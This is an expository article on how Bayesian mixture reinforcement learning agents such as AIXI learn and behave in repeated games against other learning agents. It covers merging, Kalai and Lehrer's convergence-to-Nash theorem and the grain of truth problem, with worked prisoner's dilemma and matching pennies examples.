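# How Bayesian mixture reinforcement learning agents behave among other learning agents

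## Bayesian mixture agents and environments that contain other agents

A Bayesian mixture agent is an idealised decision-maker that starts out not knowing how its environment works. It assigns a weight to each of a collection of candidate models, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted average of the models. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The best-known Bayesian mixture agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its models are all the environments that a computer program could simulate.

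Much of the theory concerns a single agent in a world with fixed but unknown rules. It is harder to work out what an agent that is optimal for its beliefs will do when the thing it is learning about is also learning about it. For example, a poker player who learns that an opponent bluffs too often will start to call, and the opponent will notice the calls and bluff less, so the habit disappears because the first player learned it. Game theory studies where this mutual adjustment could stop, while the theory of mixture agents starts from prediction and studies what each player's beliefs must contain for the predictions to come true.

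### The interaction cycle

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the general formal model. In each discrete time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. For a robot, the actions would be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the rewards scores from a human supervisor.

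A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history, and an environment ν gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. Together they determine the probability of every possible history. Leike calls the model dualistic because the agent is separate from the environment and affects it only through actions. The model fits a chess program better than it fits a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

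The agent's aim is a high total reward, but an endless sum of rewards may be infinite. A discount function deals with this by giving the reward at step t a weight γₜ, with the weights adding up to a finite number. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after history h is then

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

where the expectation runs over the futures that π and ν produce together, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights still to come. Dividing by Γₜ turns the total into a weighted average of rewards per step. The optimal value V⋆(ν, h) is the highest value that any policy reaches. Leike assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, which is enough to guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

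The discount function also determines how far ahead the agent plans. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of upcoming steps that carry all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Under the usual geometric discounting (γₜ = γᵗ with constant γ < 1), the horizon stays constant. For ε = 0.1, it is 22 steps when γ = 0.9 and 230 steps when γ = 0.99. Other discount functions can make the horizon grow with the agent's age. With γₜ = 1/t² and the same ε, an agent at step t looks about 9t steps ahead. The horizon matters a good deal when the environment contains other agents, because their reactions come later than the actions that provoke them.

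### Two repeated games

In a repeated matrix game, two players move at the same time, then see each other's moves, collect their payoffs, and play again. Each round is one step of the interaction cycle, and the other player's move is part of the percept. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, ran learning algorithms against each other in such games, including the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies.

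The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet, or defect by giving evidence. The payoffs in Poland and Hutter's version are symmetric, and the agent's are as follows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

These numbers have a convenient structure. Defecting adds exactly 1 to the agent's payoff whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation adds exactly 3 whatever the agent does. In a single round, therefore, defecting is always better, although two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would have had 3. (Dividing all payoffs by 4 brings them into Leike's range from 0 to 1 and leaves every optimal policy as it was.)

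When the game is repeated, the agent has to consider how the other player may respond to past moves. Tit for tat, the classic example of a player that responds, cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Defecting against it raises the agent's payoff by 1 in the current round but lowers it by 3 in the next.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player, the matcher, wins if the sides agree, and the other, the mismatcher, wins if they differ. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser receives 0. The players have nothing to gain by cooperating, and a player whose moves follow a pattern will lose to an opponent who recognises it.

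### The mixture and its updates

A mixture agent needs a model class, which is a finite or countably infinite set of environments, and a prior that gives each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν). The mixture ξ is the weighted average of the models' predictions:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The double bar separates the percepts, to which the models give probabilities, from the actions, which they take as inputs. The agent's own choices are thus never evidence for or against a model. Only the responses to them are. After a history h of t steps, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weights:

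w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Take a very small model class for the prisoner's dilemma. In one model the other player follows tit for tat, and in the other model it tosses a fair coin each round. Suppose that the opening round is over, that the agent cooperated in it, and that the weights stand at one half each. In the next three rounds the agent keeps cooperating, and each time the other player answers the agent's previous cooperation with a cooperation of its own. Tit for tat gave this record a probability of 1, and the coin gave it 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8. The posterior weight of tit for tat is

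(1/2 · 1) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/8) = 8/9

The weight on tit for tat rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, because each correct prediction doubles the odds in its favour. A defection in reply to a defection would also have doubled the odds, but a single defection in reply to a cooperation would have reduced the weight to zero permanently, since tit for tat gives that move zero probability.

Updating is only half of the agent. The other half is the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises value in the mixture:

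π_ξ = arg max_π V(π, ξ, h), where V(π, ξ, h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h)

In the small example this has an exact solution. Let w be the current weight of tit for tat, and let the agent discount rewards geometrically by a factor γ per round over an endless game. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 in the current round, and raises it by 3 in the next round only if the other player is following tit for tat. So the agent cooperates when 3γw is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9 the threshold for w is about 0.37, so an agent that starts at one half cooperates straight away. If tit for tat then makes a wrong prediction and is eliminated, the agent defects forever, since a coin's moves do not depend on what the agent does. An agent with a horizon of one round would defect in every round, even if it were certain that it faced tit for tat.

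Uncertainty has a price, and the formalism puts a number on it. The optimal value in the mixture can never exceed the average of the optimal values in the separate models:

V⋆(ξ, h) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V⋆(ν, h)

The reason is that the agent must choose one policy for all its models, while an informed agent could choose a different one for each. An informed agent would average 3 per round against tit for tat and 2.5 against a coin, so at equal weights the right-hand side is 2.75. The mixture agent's value with γ = 0.9 is about 2.66. The shortfall comes from rounds in which the agent cooperates with what turns out to be a coin.

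Both actions in this example reveal the same amount about the other player. Usually some actions are more informative than others, and a Bayes-optimal agent takes that into account. When it plans, it considers the percepts each action might produce and how they would change its weights, so it will try an unpromising action if what it learns could be valuable enough later. Methods that ignore the change in weights become greedy, as Poland and Hutter point out, and then need a separate rule that forces them to explore.

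### AIXI and smaller model classes

Nothing so far determines which models belong in the class. AIXI has the most inclusive answer that a computer scientist could reasonably give, namely every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, for a lifetime of m steps and without discounting. In step k the action is

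aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_q 2^(−length(q))

The last sum serves as the mixture. It covers every program q that prints exactly the percepts o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when a fixed universal computer runs it on the actions a₁…aₘ. Each program is a complete hypothesis about the environment, and its weight is 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that contradict past percepts are excluded from the sum. The alternating maxima and sums in front describe how the agent plans. It picks its best action, averages over the percepts that could follow, picks its best next action given each of them, and so on to the end of its life. Hutter adds that noisy environments need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. The class is slightly wider than the computable environments, because it includes every environment whose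 probabilities a program can approximate from below.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a benchmark, and there is some disagreement about how good a benchmark it is. Hutter regards it as the gold standard for practical general-purpose agents, though he grants that there is still no convincing notion of the sense in which it is optimal. Leike is more sceptical because the weights AIXI gives to possible environments depend on which universal computer is used to measure program length, and an unlucky choice can make the agent behave very badly. He concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This matters for questions about several agents, since two AIXIs with different reference computers may start with very different expectations about each other.

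The same recipe works with any model class, and Poland and Hutter use the name AIξ for the general agent. In their simulations the class contains only opponents whose next move depends on the previous round, which is small enough for an ordinary computer. What AIξ gives up for this is coverage. Guarantees about mixture agents usually assume that the true environment is in the class, and the smaller the class, the more the assumption asks. (Agents that choose among experts, meaning candidate policies, do without models of the environment and so avoid the assumption, at a cost in speed.)

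### Other agents as part of the environment

The formalism has one agent and one environment, so it is not obvious where a second agent should go. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins by separating the rules of the game from the players. At each step, a multi-agent environment σ takes the actions of all n agents and returns a percept to each. Agent i sees only its own actions and percepts, so it knows only as much about the other agents' actions as its percepts reveal.

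When the policies of all agents except agent i are fixed, the game and those policies together form a single mechanism that receives agent i's action and returns a percept. This mechanism is agent i's subjective environment, σᵢ. Its probabilities are calculated by multiplying the probabilities in σ by the other agents' action probabilities and summing over everything that agent i cannot see. Agent i's own policy cancels out of the calculation because it depends only on a history that agent i does see. The subjective environment includes the other agents' reactions to anything agent i does, but those agents cannot see agent i's policy.

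If the mismatcher in matching pennies always shows heads, for instance, the matcher's subjective environment is a machine that gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the other player in the prisoner's dilemma follows tit for tat, the subjective environment is a machine with one bit of memory, which stores the agent's last move. The subjective environment σᵢ is mathematically an environment like any other, so the mixture, the posterior and the Bayes-optimal policy apply to it unchanged.

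They apply even when the other player learns. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, with probabilities that never change. Leike notes that other learning agents violate this assumption. Their behaviour depends on what they have learned, and therefore on the more distant past, and it changes while the algorithm is still trying to estimate it. The models in a Bayesian mixture instead assign probabilities to percepts given the whole history, so they can represent an agent that changes its behaviour after seeing enough evidence. The mixture agent can therefore treat another agent's learning as one more pattern to predict.

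For example, suppose the mismatcher in matching pennies tallies the matcher's past moves, assumes the more frequent side will come up again, and shows the opposite side, or heads if the counts are equal. Game theorists call this learning rule fictitious play, and it is entirely predictable. A matcher that alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, wins every round. When the counts are equal, both players show heads. This puts heads ahead, so the mismatcher switches to tails, and the matcher's tails levels the counts again. An agent that modelled the mismatcher as a coin with a fixed bias would estimate a bias of one half from the same record and have no reason to prefer either side. A mixture agent with the tally rule in its class would give that rule more weight as play went on and could then exploit it.

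An algorithm for Markov decision processes learns by returning to the same state many times and averaging over what happened there. A mixture agent that drops the Markov assumption cannot do this, because a whole history never recurs. It can generalise from past to future only through its models, so it has no basis for predicting the other player if none of them resembles that player. The tally rule is a short program, so it has a respectable weight in AIXI's prior. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that when the other player is a second AIXI, the true environment is outside the first one's model class. The search for large classes without this defect is called the grain of truth problem.

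### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A mixture agent is optimal for its beliefs by construction. Whether it does well against the players who are actually there is a separate matter, and game theory has the vocabulary for it. In the notation above, agent i's policy πᵢ is an ε-best response after history h if

V⋆(σᵢ, h) − V(πᵢ, σᵢ, h) < ε

that is, if no other policy would gain ε or more against what the others are in fact doing. When every agent plays an ε-best response at the same time, the agents are in an ε-Nash equilibrium. With a difference of exactly zero for everyone it is a Nash equilibrium in the ordinary sense, and no agent can gain anything by changing its policy alone.

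In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium, because cooperating with a player who always defects earns 0 instead of 1 and improves nothing later. Two players who follow tit for tat are also in equilibrium if γ is above 1/3, because an extra 1 now is then worth less than 3 in the next round. Each player earns 1 per round in the first equilibrium and 3 in the second. A theorem that learning agents approach some Nash equilibrium therefore does not establish whether they end up cooperating, which is often the main question.

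Matching pennies has no such ambiguity. Leike shows that the only pair of mutually optimal policies is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability in every round. If one player favours heads, the other does best by always making the choice that beats heads, and favouring heads is then no longer a best response. Against an opponent who randomises evenly, every policy earns one half on average, so neither player has a reason to prefer randomising to any other policy.

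A best response is defined using the true subjective environment σᵢ, but a mixture agent maximises value in ξ, so it can fail to play a best response even when the model class contains σᵢ. Suppose the earlier agent that weighs tit for tat against a coin, with γ = 0.9, gives tit for tat a weight of 0.3 after the opening round, and the other player really does follow tit for tat. The weight is below the threshold of 0.37, so the agent defects, which is optimal given its beliefs but a mistake against the actual opponent. In that same round, the other player copies the agent's opening cooperation, which raises the weight to 0.46. From then on the agent cooperates and plays a best response. It corrects its mistake this quickly because the true opponent had positive weight from the start, and because every round of this game tests the tit-for-tat model, whichever action the agent takes.

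## When a mixture agent learns to predict the other agents

The agent that misjudged tit for tat recovered because its prior gave the true opponent some weight. The same condition is enough in general, and the argument starts from one inequality. Let μ be the true environment, which in a game is the agent's subjective environment, and suppose that the model class contains μ with prior weight w. The mixture ξ is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w times μ. Dropping the other terms can only make the sum smaller, so for every history

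ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w · μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Leike calls this property dominance. However long the history becomes, ξ never underrates what happened by more than a factor of 1/w.

### A limit on total prediction error

Dividing μ by ξ and taking logarithms turns dominance into ln(μ/ξ) ≤ ln(1/w). The average of the left-hand side over the histories that μ produces is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the relative entropy of a long history splits into one contribution from each step. If dₜ is the relative entropy between the true probabilities of the percept at step t and the mixture's prediction of it, then

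E[d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …] ≤ ln(1/w)

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of steps, so the same finite bound on total expected error holds whether the agent plays a hundred rounds or forever. Its expected error per step must therefore tend to zero.

In the earlier example, tit for tat had a weight of one half. The mixture gave the three cooperative replies probabilities of 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. Their product is 9/16, so the error so far is ln(16/9), or about 0.58. As cooperation continues, the product falls towards 1/2 but never below it, so the total error approaches the bound, ln 2, or about 0.69.

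In a deterministic environment, the bound limits the number of mistakes the agent can make. Suppose the agent always predicts the percept that ξ makes most likely. When a prediction is wrong, ξ assigned the percept that occurred a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the probability ξ assigns to the record. That probability cannot fall below w, so the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. If a program of 100 bits computes everything the environment returns, including the other player's moves, AIXI makes at most about 100 mistakes.

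An agent will make mistakes in predicting an opponent that randomises, however well it knows that opponent, so the useful measure is how many more mistakes it makes than a predictor that knows μ. Leike proves that if there are two possible percepts and their true probabilities always stay at least ε away from one half, the expected excess is at most ln(1/w)/ε. With w = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, the bound is about 23 extra mistakes over an endless game.

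### Merging

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that small errors at each step do not add up over an endless future. Their theorem concerns the probability of any event in the whole infinite future, such as the other player never defecting again. In Leike's version, which states the strong form of merging, the largest gap between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to any such event, after the history so far, tends to zero with probability one.

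The theorem requires only absolute continuity, which is slightly weaker than dominance and means that every event with a positive true probability also has a positive probability under the agent's beliefs. An example adapted from Leike shows the difference. A player in matching pennies shows heads with probability 2/3 until its first tails, and tosses a fair coin from then on. Its opponent believes that every toss is fair. The probability this belief gives to an initial run of n heads is too low by a factor of (4/3)ⁿ, which grows without limit, so dominance fails. But the run ends with probability one, and the belief is exactly right afterwards, so absolute continuity holds.

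Conversely, if an agent's beliefs never rule out a finite record that could occur, they merge with the truth in the strong sense only if absolute continuity holds. An agent can learn to predict just the next few rounds under a weaker condition. For example, an agent using Laplace's rule, which estimates a coin's bias from the counts so far, learns to predict the next few tosses of any biased coin, although no single rule merges strongly with coins of every bias.

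Merging concerns the agent's predictions, not the weights of individual models. If an agent always cooperates and divides its prior between tit for tat and unconditional cooperation, both models predict cooperation in every round, so their weights never change. The agent predicts the other player's moves perfectly but never learns which of the two strategies it is facing.

Leike derives a result about values from merging. The value of a policy is an average of rewards between 0 and 1, so if two environments give every event nearly the same probability, the policy has nearly the same value in both. For the policy π that the agent actually follows,

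V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

with probability one as the history h grows. This is on-policy value convergence, and for agents with a bounded horizon it needs only correct forecasts of the next few rounds. The agent learns what its own behaviour is worth. It may not learn what other behaviour would be worth, because a better policy that ξ underrates is one the agent has no reason to try, and without trying it the agent gets no evidence about it.

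### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

So far μ has been an arbitrary environment. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers a game in which every player learns in this way at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem's conditions in terms of mixture agents.

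The players repeat the same game forever, and each of them knows its own payoffs, which depend only on the moves in the current round. No player needs to know the payoffs of the others or to assume that they are rational. (On this point Wyeth and colleagues correct Leike and colleagues, who had required each player to know that the others are Bayesian.)

All the players see every move after each round, so they share one history. If anyone departs from the expected course of play, everyone can see who did.

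Each player has a belief about the policy of every other player, and its beliefs about different players are independent. In a game of three, a player may be unsure what each of the others will do, but it cannot believe that they have agreed on a joint plan and be unsure which plan it is. This condition has no effect in a two-player game, where each player has only one other player to predict. A belief spread over many policies for one player is equivalent to a single policy that randomises. For example, suppose an agent gives equal probability to the other player using tit for tat and choosing by coin flip. As long as both players keep cooperating, the equivalent policy cooperates with probability 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10.

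Every player follows a policy that maximises its expected discounted payoff given its beliefs.

The last premise, the grain of truth, is that each player's prior gives positive weight to the policies that the others actually follow. (Absolute continuity is enough for the proof.) The premise is hard to satisfy because those policies are optimal replies to the others' own beliefs, which are themselves about the first player. It is easy to satisfy only in the trivial case where everyone is certain from the start that everyone will play a particular Nash equilibrium, so that their beliefs are already correct and they have nothing to learn.

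Under these premises, for every ε > 0, with probability one, there is a time after which the players' behaviour is ε-close to the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Here, ε-close means that, with high probability, the actual process and the equilibrium assign nearly the same probabilities to what comes next.

### Policies that cooperate until a fixed time

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the premises with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues also use this example. With rounds numbered from 0, the policy πₜ cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The policy π₀ therefore defects from the beginning, and π_∞ never defects first. The class consists of π_∞ and all the πₜ.

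A player who believes that the other's policy is in this class has an optimal reply that is also in the class, whatever its prior. Once either player has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect. Until then, a player only has to choose when to defect. If it first defects in round t and then keeps defecting, it is following πₜ, and if it never defects, it is following π_∞. So if two players each give positive prior weight to every policy in the class and play these optimal replies, each has given positive weight to the policy the other actually follows.

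The optimal time to defect depends on the player's beliefs. Suppose a player with γ = 0.9 believes that with probability q the other player will defect from now on, and that otherwise it will cooperate for as long as the first player does. The payoffs are those in the earlier table, and the sums below are total discounted payoffs, not divided by Γₜ.

| | Other defects from now on | Other cooperates as long as the player does |
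|---|---|---|
| Defect now | 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 | 4 + 0.9 · 10 = 13 |
| Cooperate now | 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 | 3 · 10 = 30 |

The 10 in these sums is the worth of receiving 1 in every round forever. In the lower left cell the player cooperates once, sees the defection and defects from then on. Defecting now is better when

10q + 13(1 − q) > 9q + 30(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 17(1 − q), or q > 17/18. At exactly 17/18 both sides equal 183/18, about 10.17. Cooperating once with a defector costs 1, whereas a defection that wrecks a lasting partnership costs 17, so the player should hold back unless it is about 94.4% sure of being betrayed. For other discount factors above 1/3 the threshold is (3γ − 1)/(2γ), which is 1/2 when γ = 0.5.

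Leike and colleagues say the optimal policy is to defect once the probability of an early defection by the other player exceeds a constant that depends on the discount function. This is slightly simplified, because the threshold also depends on what would happen afterwards. Suppose that the other player, if it does not defect now, is certain to defect two rounds from now. By waiting, the agent can gain only one profitable defection in the next round, so defecting now is better once q exceeds 1 − 1/(3γ), or 0.63.

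Two players with beliefs of this kind either cooperate forever or defect forever. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the priors. If each player starts 95% sure that the other is π₀ and gives the remaining 5% to π_∞, both defect in round 0. Each sees the defection it expected, and they earn 1 per round from then on. If each is instead 94% sure, both cooperate in round 0, learn that the other is not π₀, and earn 3 per round forever. The premises of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem hold in both cases, so the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach, or whether it is a good one.

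The theorem also limits only the total error, to at most ln(1/w), and not when the errors occur. Suppose one player follows πₜ with t equal to a million, perhaps because it expects the other to defect one round later. Suppose the other player gave this policy a weight w of 2⁻²⁰, which makes the bound about 14, and gave nearly all the remaining weight to π_∞. The second player then predicts the next move almost perfectly for a million rounds before making one very large error.

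The class is also fragile, since adding tit for tat to it destroys the grain of truth, as Leike and colleagues point out. Suppose a player gives π₀ a weight of 0.7 and tit for tat a weight of 0.3, again with γ = 0.9. If it opens with cooperation and then adapts to what it sees, it gets 9 against π₀ and 30 against tit for tat, or 15.3 on average. If it opens with a defection instead, it gets 10 against π₀. Against tit for tat it gets 4 in the opening round, recognises its opponent by the cooperative opening, cooperates in the next round for 0 while tit for tat retaliates, and earns 3 per round afterwards. That totals 28.3, which raises the average to 15.49. The optimal policy therefore defects first and then switches to cooperation if the other player opened with cooperation. This policy is outside the enlarged class, because tit for tat never opens with a defection and none of the πₜ ever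 returns to cooperation after defecting.

### Beliefs that fit only what happens

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem describes the play that results, and the players' policies need not form an equilibrium. After enough rounds, merging makes each player's beliefs accurate along the path of play, and each player's policy is optimal for those beliefs. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium. The players can still be wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

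Consider two players in the prisoner's dilemma, each with γ = 0.9. Each gives a weight of 0.95 to a player who always defects and 0.05 to suspicious tit for tat, which defects in round 0 and then copies the opponent's last move. As long as a player defects, both models predict defection, and the weights do not move. The player could test them by cooperating once. Against a permanent defector the test brings its total down from 10 to 9. Against suspicious tit for tat the test is very profitable. The other's reply comes in round 1, when the player must move again without having seen it, and a player that expects so little from the test does best to defect in that round. If the other turns out to have cooperated, the player makes up in round 2 for 0 and cooperates from then on. Against suspicious tit for tat this yields

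0 + 0.9 · 4 + 0 + 0.729 · 30 = 25.47

A test is worthwhile only if 25.47w + 9(1 − w) exceeds 10, where w is the weight of suspicious tit for tat, so w must be above 0.061. Cooperating in round 1 as well would yield 27 against suspicious tit for tat but only 8.1 against a permanent defector, so w would have to be above about 0.1. When w is 0.05, therefore, both players defect forever.

Now suppose that both players actually follow suspicious tit for tat. This policy is optimal under their beliefs because it defects in every round they expect to occur. (Its reply to an unexpected cooperation doesn't affect this, since neither model gives cooperation any probability while the player itself keeps defecting.) Each player gave the other's real policy a positive weight, so all of Kalai and Lehrer's premises hold. Both predict each other's moves perfectly and know exactly what their own behaviour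 is worth. Yet either could raise its total from 10 to 27 by cooperating from the start, because the other would copy it. Their policies are therefore far from a Nash equilibrium, although they produce the same play as two players who always defect, whose policies do form a Nash equilibrium.

The example also indicates how the proof gets from subjective equilibrium to Nash equilibrium. The proof keeps the players' behaviour along the path of play and changes only what they would do off it. If one player deviates, the others now respond the way that player believed they would. Each player then faces exactly the opponents it had in mind, so its policy is a best response, and the revised policies are in Nash equilibrium with the play unchanged. In the example, the revised players respond to a first cooperation by cooperating with a probability of only 5%. This step relies on the premises about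 the game. Since all moves are visible, everyone can see who deviated and knows whose expectations to act out. Because beliefs about different players are independent, the others can act them out without coordinating. And because each player knows its own payoffs, it correctly values the responses it expects, even if it is wrong about how the others would originally have responded.

### Players who never need to randomise

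In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. But a Bayes-optimal player never has to randomise, because it plays whichever side has the higher expected value and can play either if the values are equal. As Wyeth and colleagues remark, it is therefore surprising that purely Bayesian players approach a mixed equilibrium without any artificial exploration.

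Suppose both players were deterministic and each had a grain of truth, meaning that each gave the other's policy a positive weight. Each would then make only finitely many wrong guesses about the other's moves. If they cared only about the current round, the matcher and the mismatcher would both eventually win every round. But exactly one of them wins each round, so at least one must have lacked a grain of truth. The same holds for patient players. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the play of two optimal players who each have a grain of truth must come to resemble the tosses of two fair coins, and a fixed sequence of moves never does.

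Where the theorem applies to matching pennies, therefore, the players do randomise. Randomising is optimal for them only when their beliefs make heads and tails exactly equal in value. Many policies are optimal in such a tie, some of them deterministic, but the grain of truth premise requires each player to follow one to which the other player's prior gave weight. Wyeth and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction by pointing out that the deterministic optimal policies exist but may lie outside the class that the players believe in.

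When players are patient, their approach to even randomisation can be hard to see in any one round. With discount factor γ, a single round accounts for a share 1 − γ of the total value. At γ = 0.99, a player that is certain to show heads in one round lets its opponent gain at most 0.5%. An ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01 allows this, and the theorem constrains individual rounds only when ε is small compared with 1 − γ.

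The whole account depends on exact ties, and it is not obvious where they would come from. Wyeth and colleagues obtain them from a special device that all the players share. But *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games in which the players know too little about each other's payoffs and almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

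## Why the agents' models rarely include each other

Applying Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to a whole class of mixture agents requires a class of policies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of this kind. Kalai and Lehrer raised the problem in 1993, and most results published over the next two decades were impossibility proofs.

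### The problem stated exactly

Wyeth and colleagues start from a class P of policies and a class G of games. Each agent i has a mixture ξᵢ as its belief about its subjective environment σᵢ. The two classes contain a grain of truth if

σᵢ ≪ ξᵢ and π⋆(ξᵢ) ∈ P

for every agent i, every game in G, and every choice of policies from P for the other agents. The sign ≪ stands for absolute continuity, and π⋆(ξᵢ) is some Bayes-optimal policy for the belief ξᵢ. When the agents do not know which game they are playing, Wyeth and colleagues need a stronger property, in which the prior gives σᵢ itself a positive weight.

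The problem is to find interesting classes with this property. "Interesting" has no formal definition here, but a common benchmark is that P should contain every computable policy.

A small class of policies makes the other agents easier to predict, but a large class is more likely to contain the best reply to them. Both conditions hold in the trivial case where everyone expects the same single Nash equilibrium. The class of all policies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give a positive weight to each member. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that no forecasting rule can predict all of these policies well. For any such rule, an opponent with two moves can always make the one to which the rule assigns the lower probability, so the forecast is off by at least one half in every round.

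Hutter included the problem in his 2009 list of open problems about universal agents such as AIXI. He wrote in it that the convergence results for AIXI were much weaker than those for a predictor that does not act.

### Repairing the class with tit for tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, adding tit for tat to the policies πₜ left a best reply outside the class. That reply is to defect first and then make peace with a player that opened with cooperation. One might try to repair the class by adding this reply too.

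The repair fails one round later. Suppose a player with γ = 0.9 gives a weight of 0.7 to π₁, which cooperates in round 0 and defects from round 1 on, and a weight of 0.3 to tit for tat. The table compares the total discounted payoffs of three plans. In each plan, once the player knows which opponent it has, it either always cooperates or always defects from then on.

| Plan | Against π₁ | Against tit for tat | Weighted average |
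|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, cooperate, defect, then adapt | 12.1 | 26.92 | 16.55 |
| Cooperate, cooperate, then adapt | 11.1 | 30 | 16.77 |
| Cooperate, defect, then adapt | 12 | 28.47 | 16.94 |

The last plan is optimal, but it is not in the repaired class. It defects without provocation, which tit for tat never does. It then returns to cooperation, which none of the πₜ does, and it opens with cooperation, unlike the reply added to repair the class. One could add this plan too, and a similar one for every later round, but each addition makes new beliefs possible, and the best replies to those beliefs may again lie outside the class.

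### AIXI is outside its own model class

At the other end of the scale is the class of all computable opponents. If the matcher in matching pennies knows the rules and gives positive weight to every opponent in this class, no program can compute an optimal policy for it. Suppose a program could. A mismatcher could then run this program on the history that both players see and always show the opposite side. This mismatcher is computable, so the matcher has given it positive weight and will learn to predict it. The matcher will then expect to lose every round in the near future, although it could expect to win half of them by tossing a coin, so its policy is not optimal.

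Nachbar proved a general version of this result for players who know the game. It also covers policies that are only within ε of optimal after every history the player considers possible, if ε is small enough. He traces the difficulty to the players' beliefs. No program can list programs for all the computable policies and nothing else, so a belief that gives weight to all of these policies is incomputable. A player with a computable belief can compute a nearly optimal reply, but its belief must leave out some computable opponents.

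AIXI is not computable, but Hutter wrote in 2009 that its actions are limit-computable if it has a fixed finite lifetime. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though without any indication that it has settled. Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI in general is not even limit-computable. Choosing the best action is harder than estimating values, because when two actions are equally good, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing forever.

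Leike and Hutter also proved that ε-optimal versions of AIXI are limit-computable. For example, a program can keep its current action until another action's estimate is more than ε/2 higher, and then switch to the action with the highest estimate. Once the estimates have nearly stopped changing, the program can switch at most once more, and its final action is within ε of the best.

This does not bring AIXI's near-optimal versions into its model class. The class contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. If the other player does not randomise, a program can find its move by waiting until the estimate for one move exceeds one half. Such a player is therefore computable in the ordinary sense, which a limit-computable player need not be. Two AIXIs may still predict each other if their joint play follows a computable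 pattern, such as permanent defection, but the prior no longer guarantees that they will.

### Three conditions that cannot hold together

The argument about the matcher requires only that the opponent's policy be a trivial variation on the matcher's own, which makes it hard to justify considering one possible and not the other. It therefore depends less on computability than it seems to. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, bases a general theorem on this similarity between the policies. The paper appeared in *Econometrica* in 2005 and extends a theorem he published there in 1997.

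Two players repeat a known game forever and see each other's moves. Each has a belief about the other's policy. Each player is also assigned a set of policies, which one can think of as the policies its opponent considers possible. Nachbar places three conditions on these sets.

The sets of policies are learnable if, whichever policies the players follow from them, the share of rounds in which either player inaccurately forecasts the other's next move approaches zero.

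They are consistent if, for every ε > 0, each player has a policy in its own set that is within ε of optimal for its belief. The policy must meet this standard after every history the player considers possible, not only at the start of the game.

Nachbar calls the remaining condition CS, for caution and symmetry. It requires the sets to be closed under simple variations. If one player's set contains a deterministic policy, the other's must contain a policy that makes the same choices under different labels, for instance tails wherever the original plays heads. The two need to correspond only along the path of play, and only in nearly all rounds. For every randomising policy in a set, the set must also contain a deterministic policy that uses only moves to which the randomising policy gives more than some fixed probability. Any set defined by a standard limit on complexity, such as the policies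 that remember only the last k rounds or the policies that a computer program can carry out, satisfies CS.

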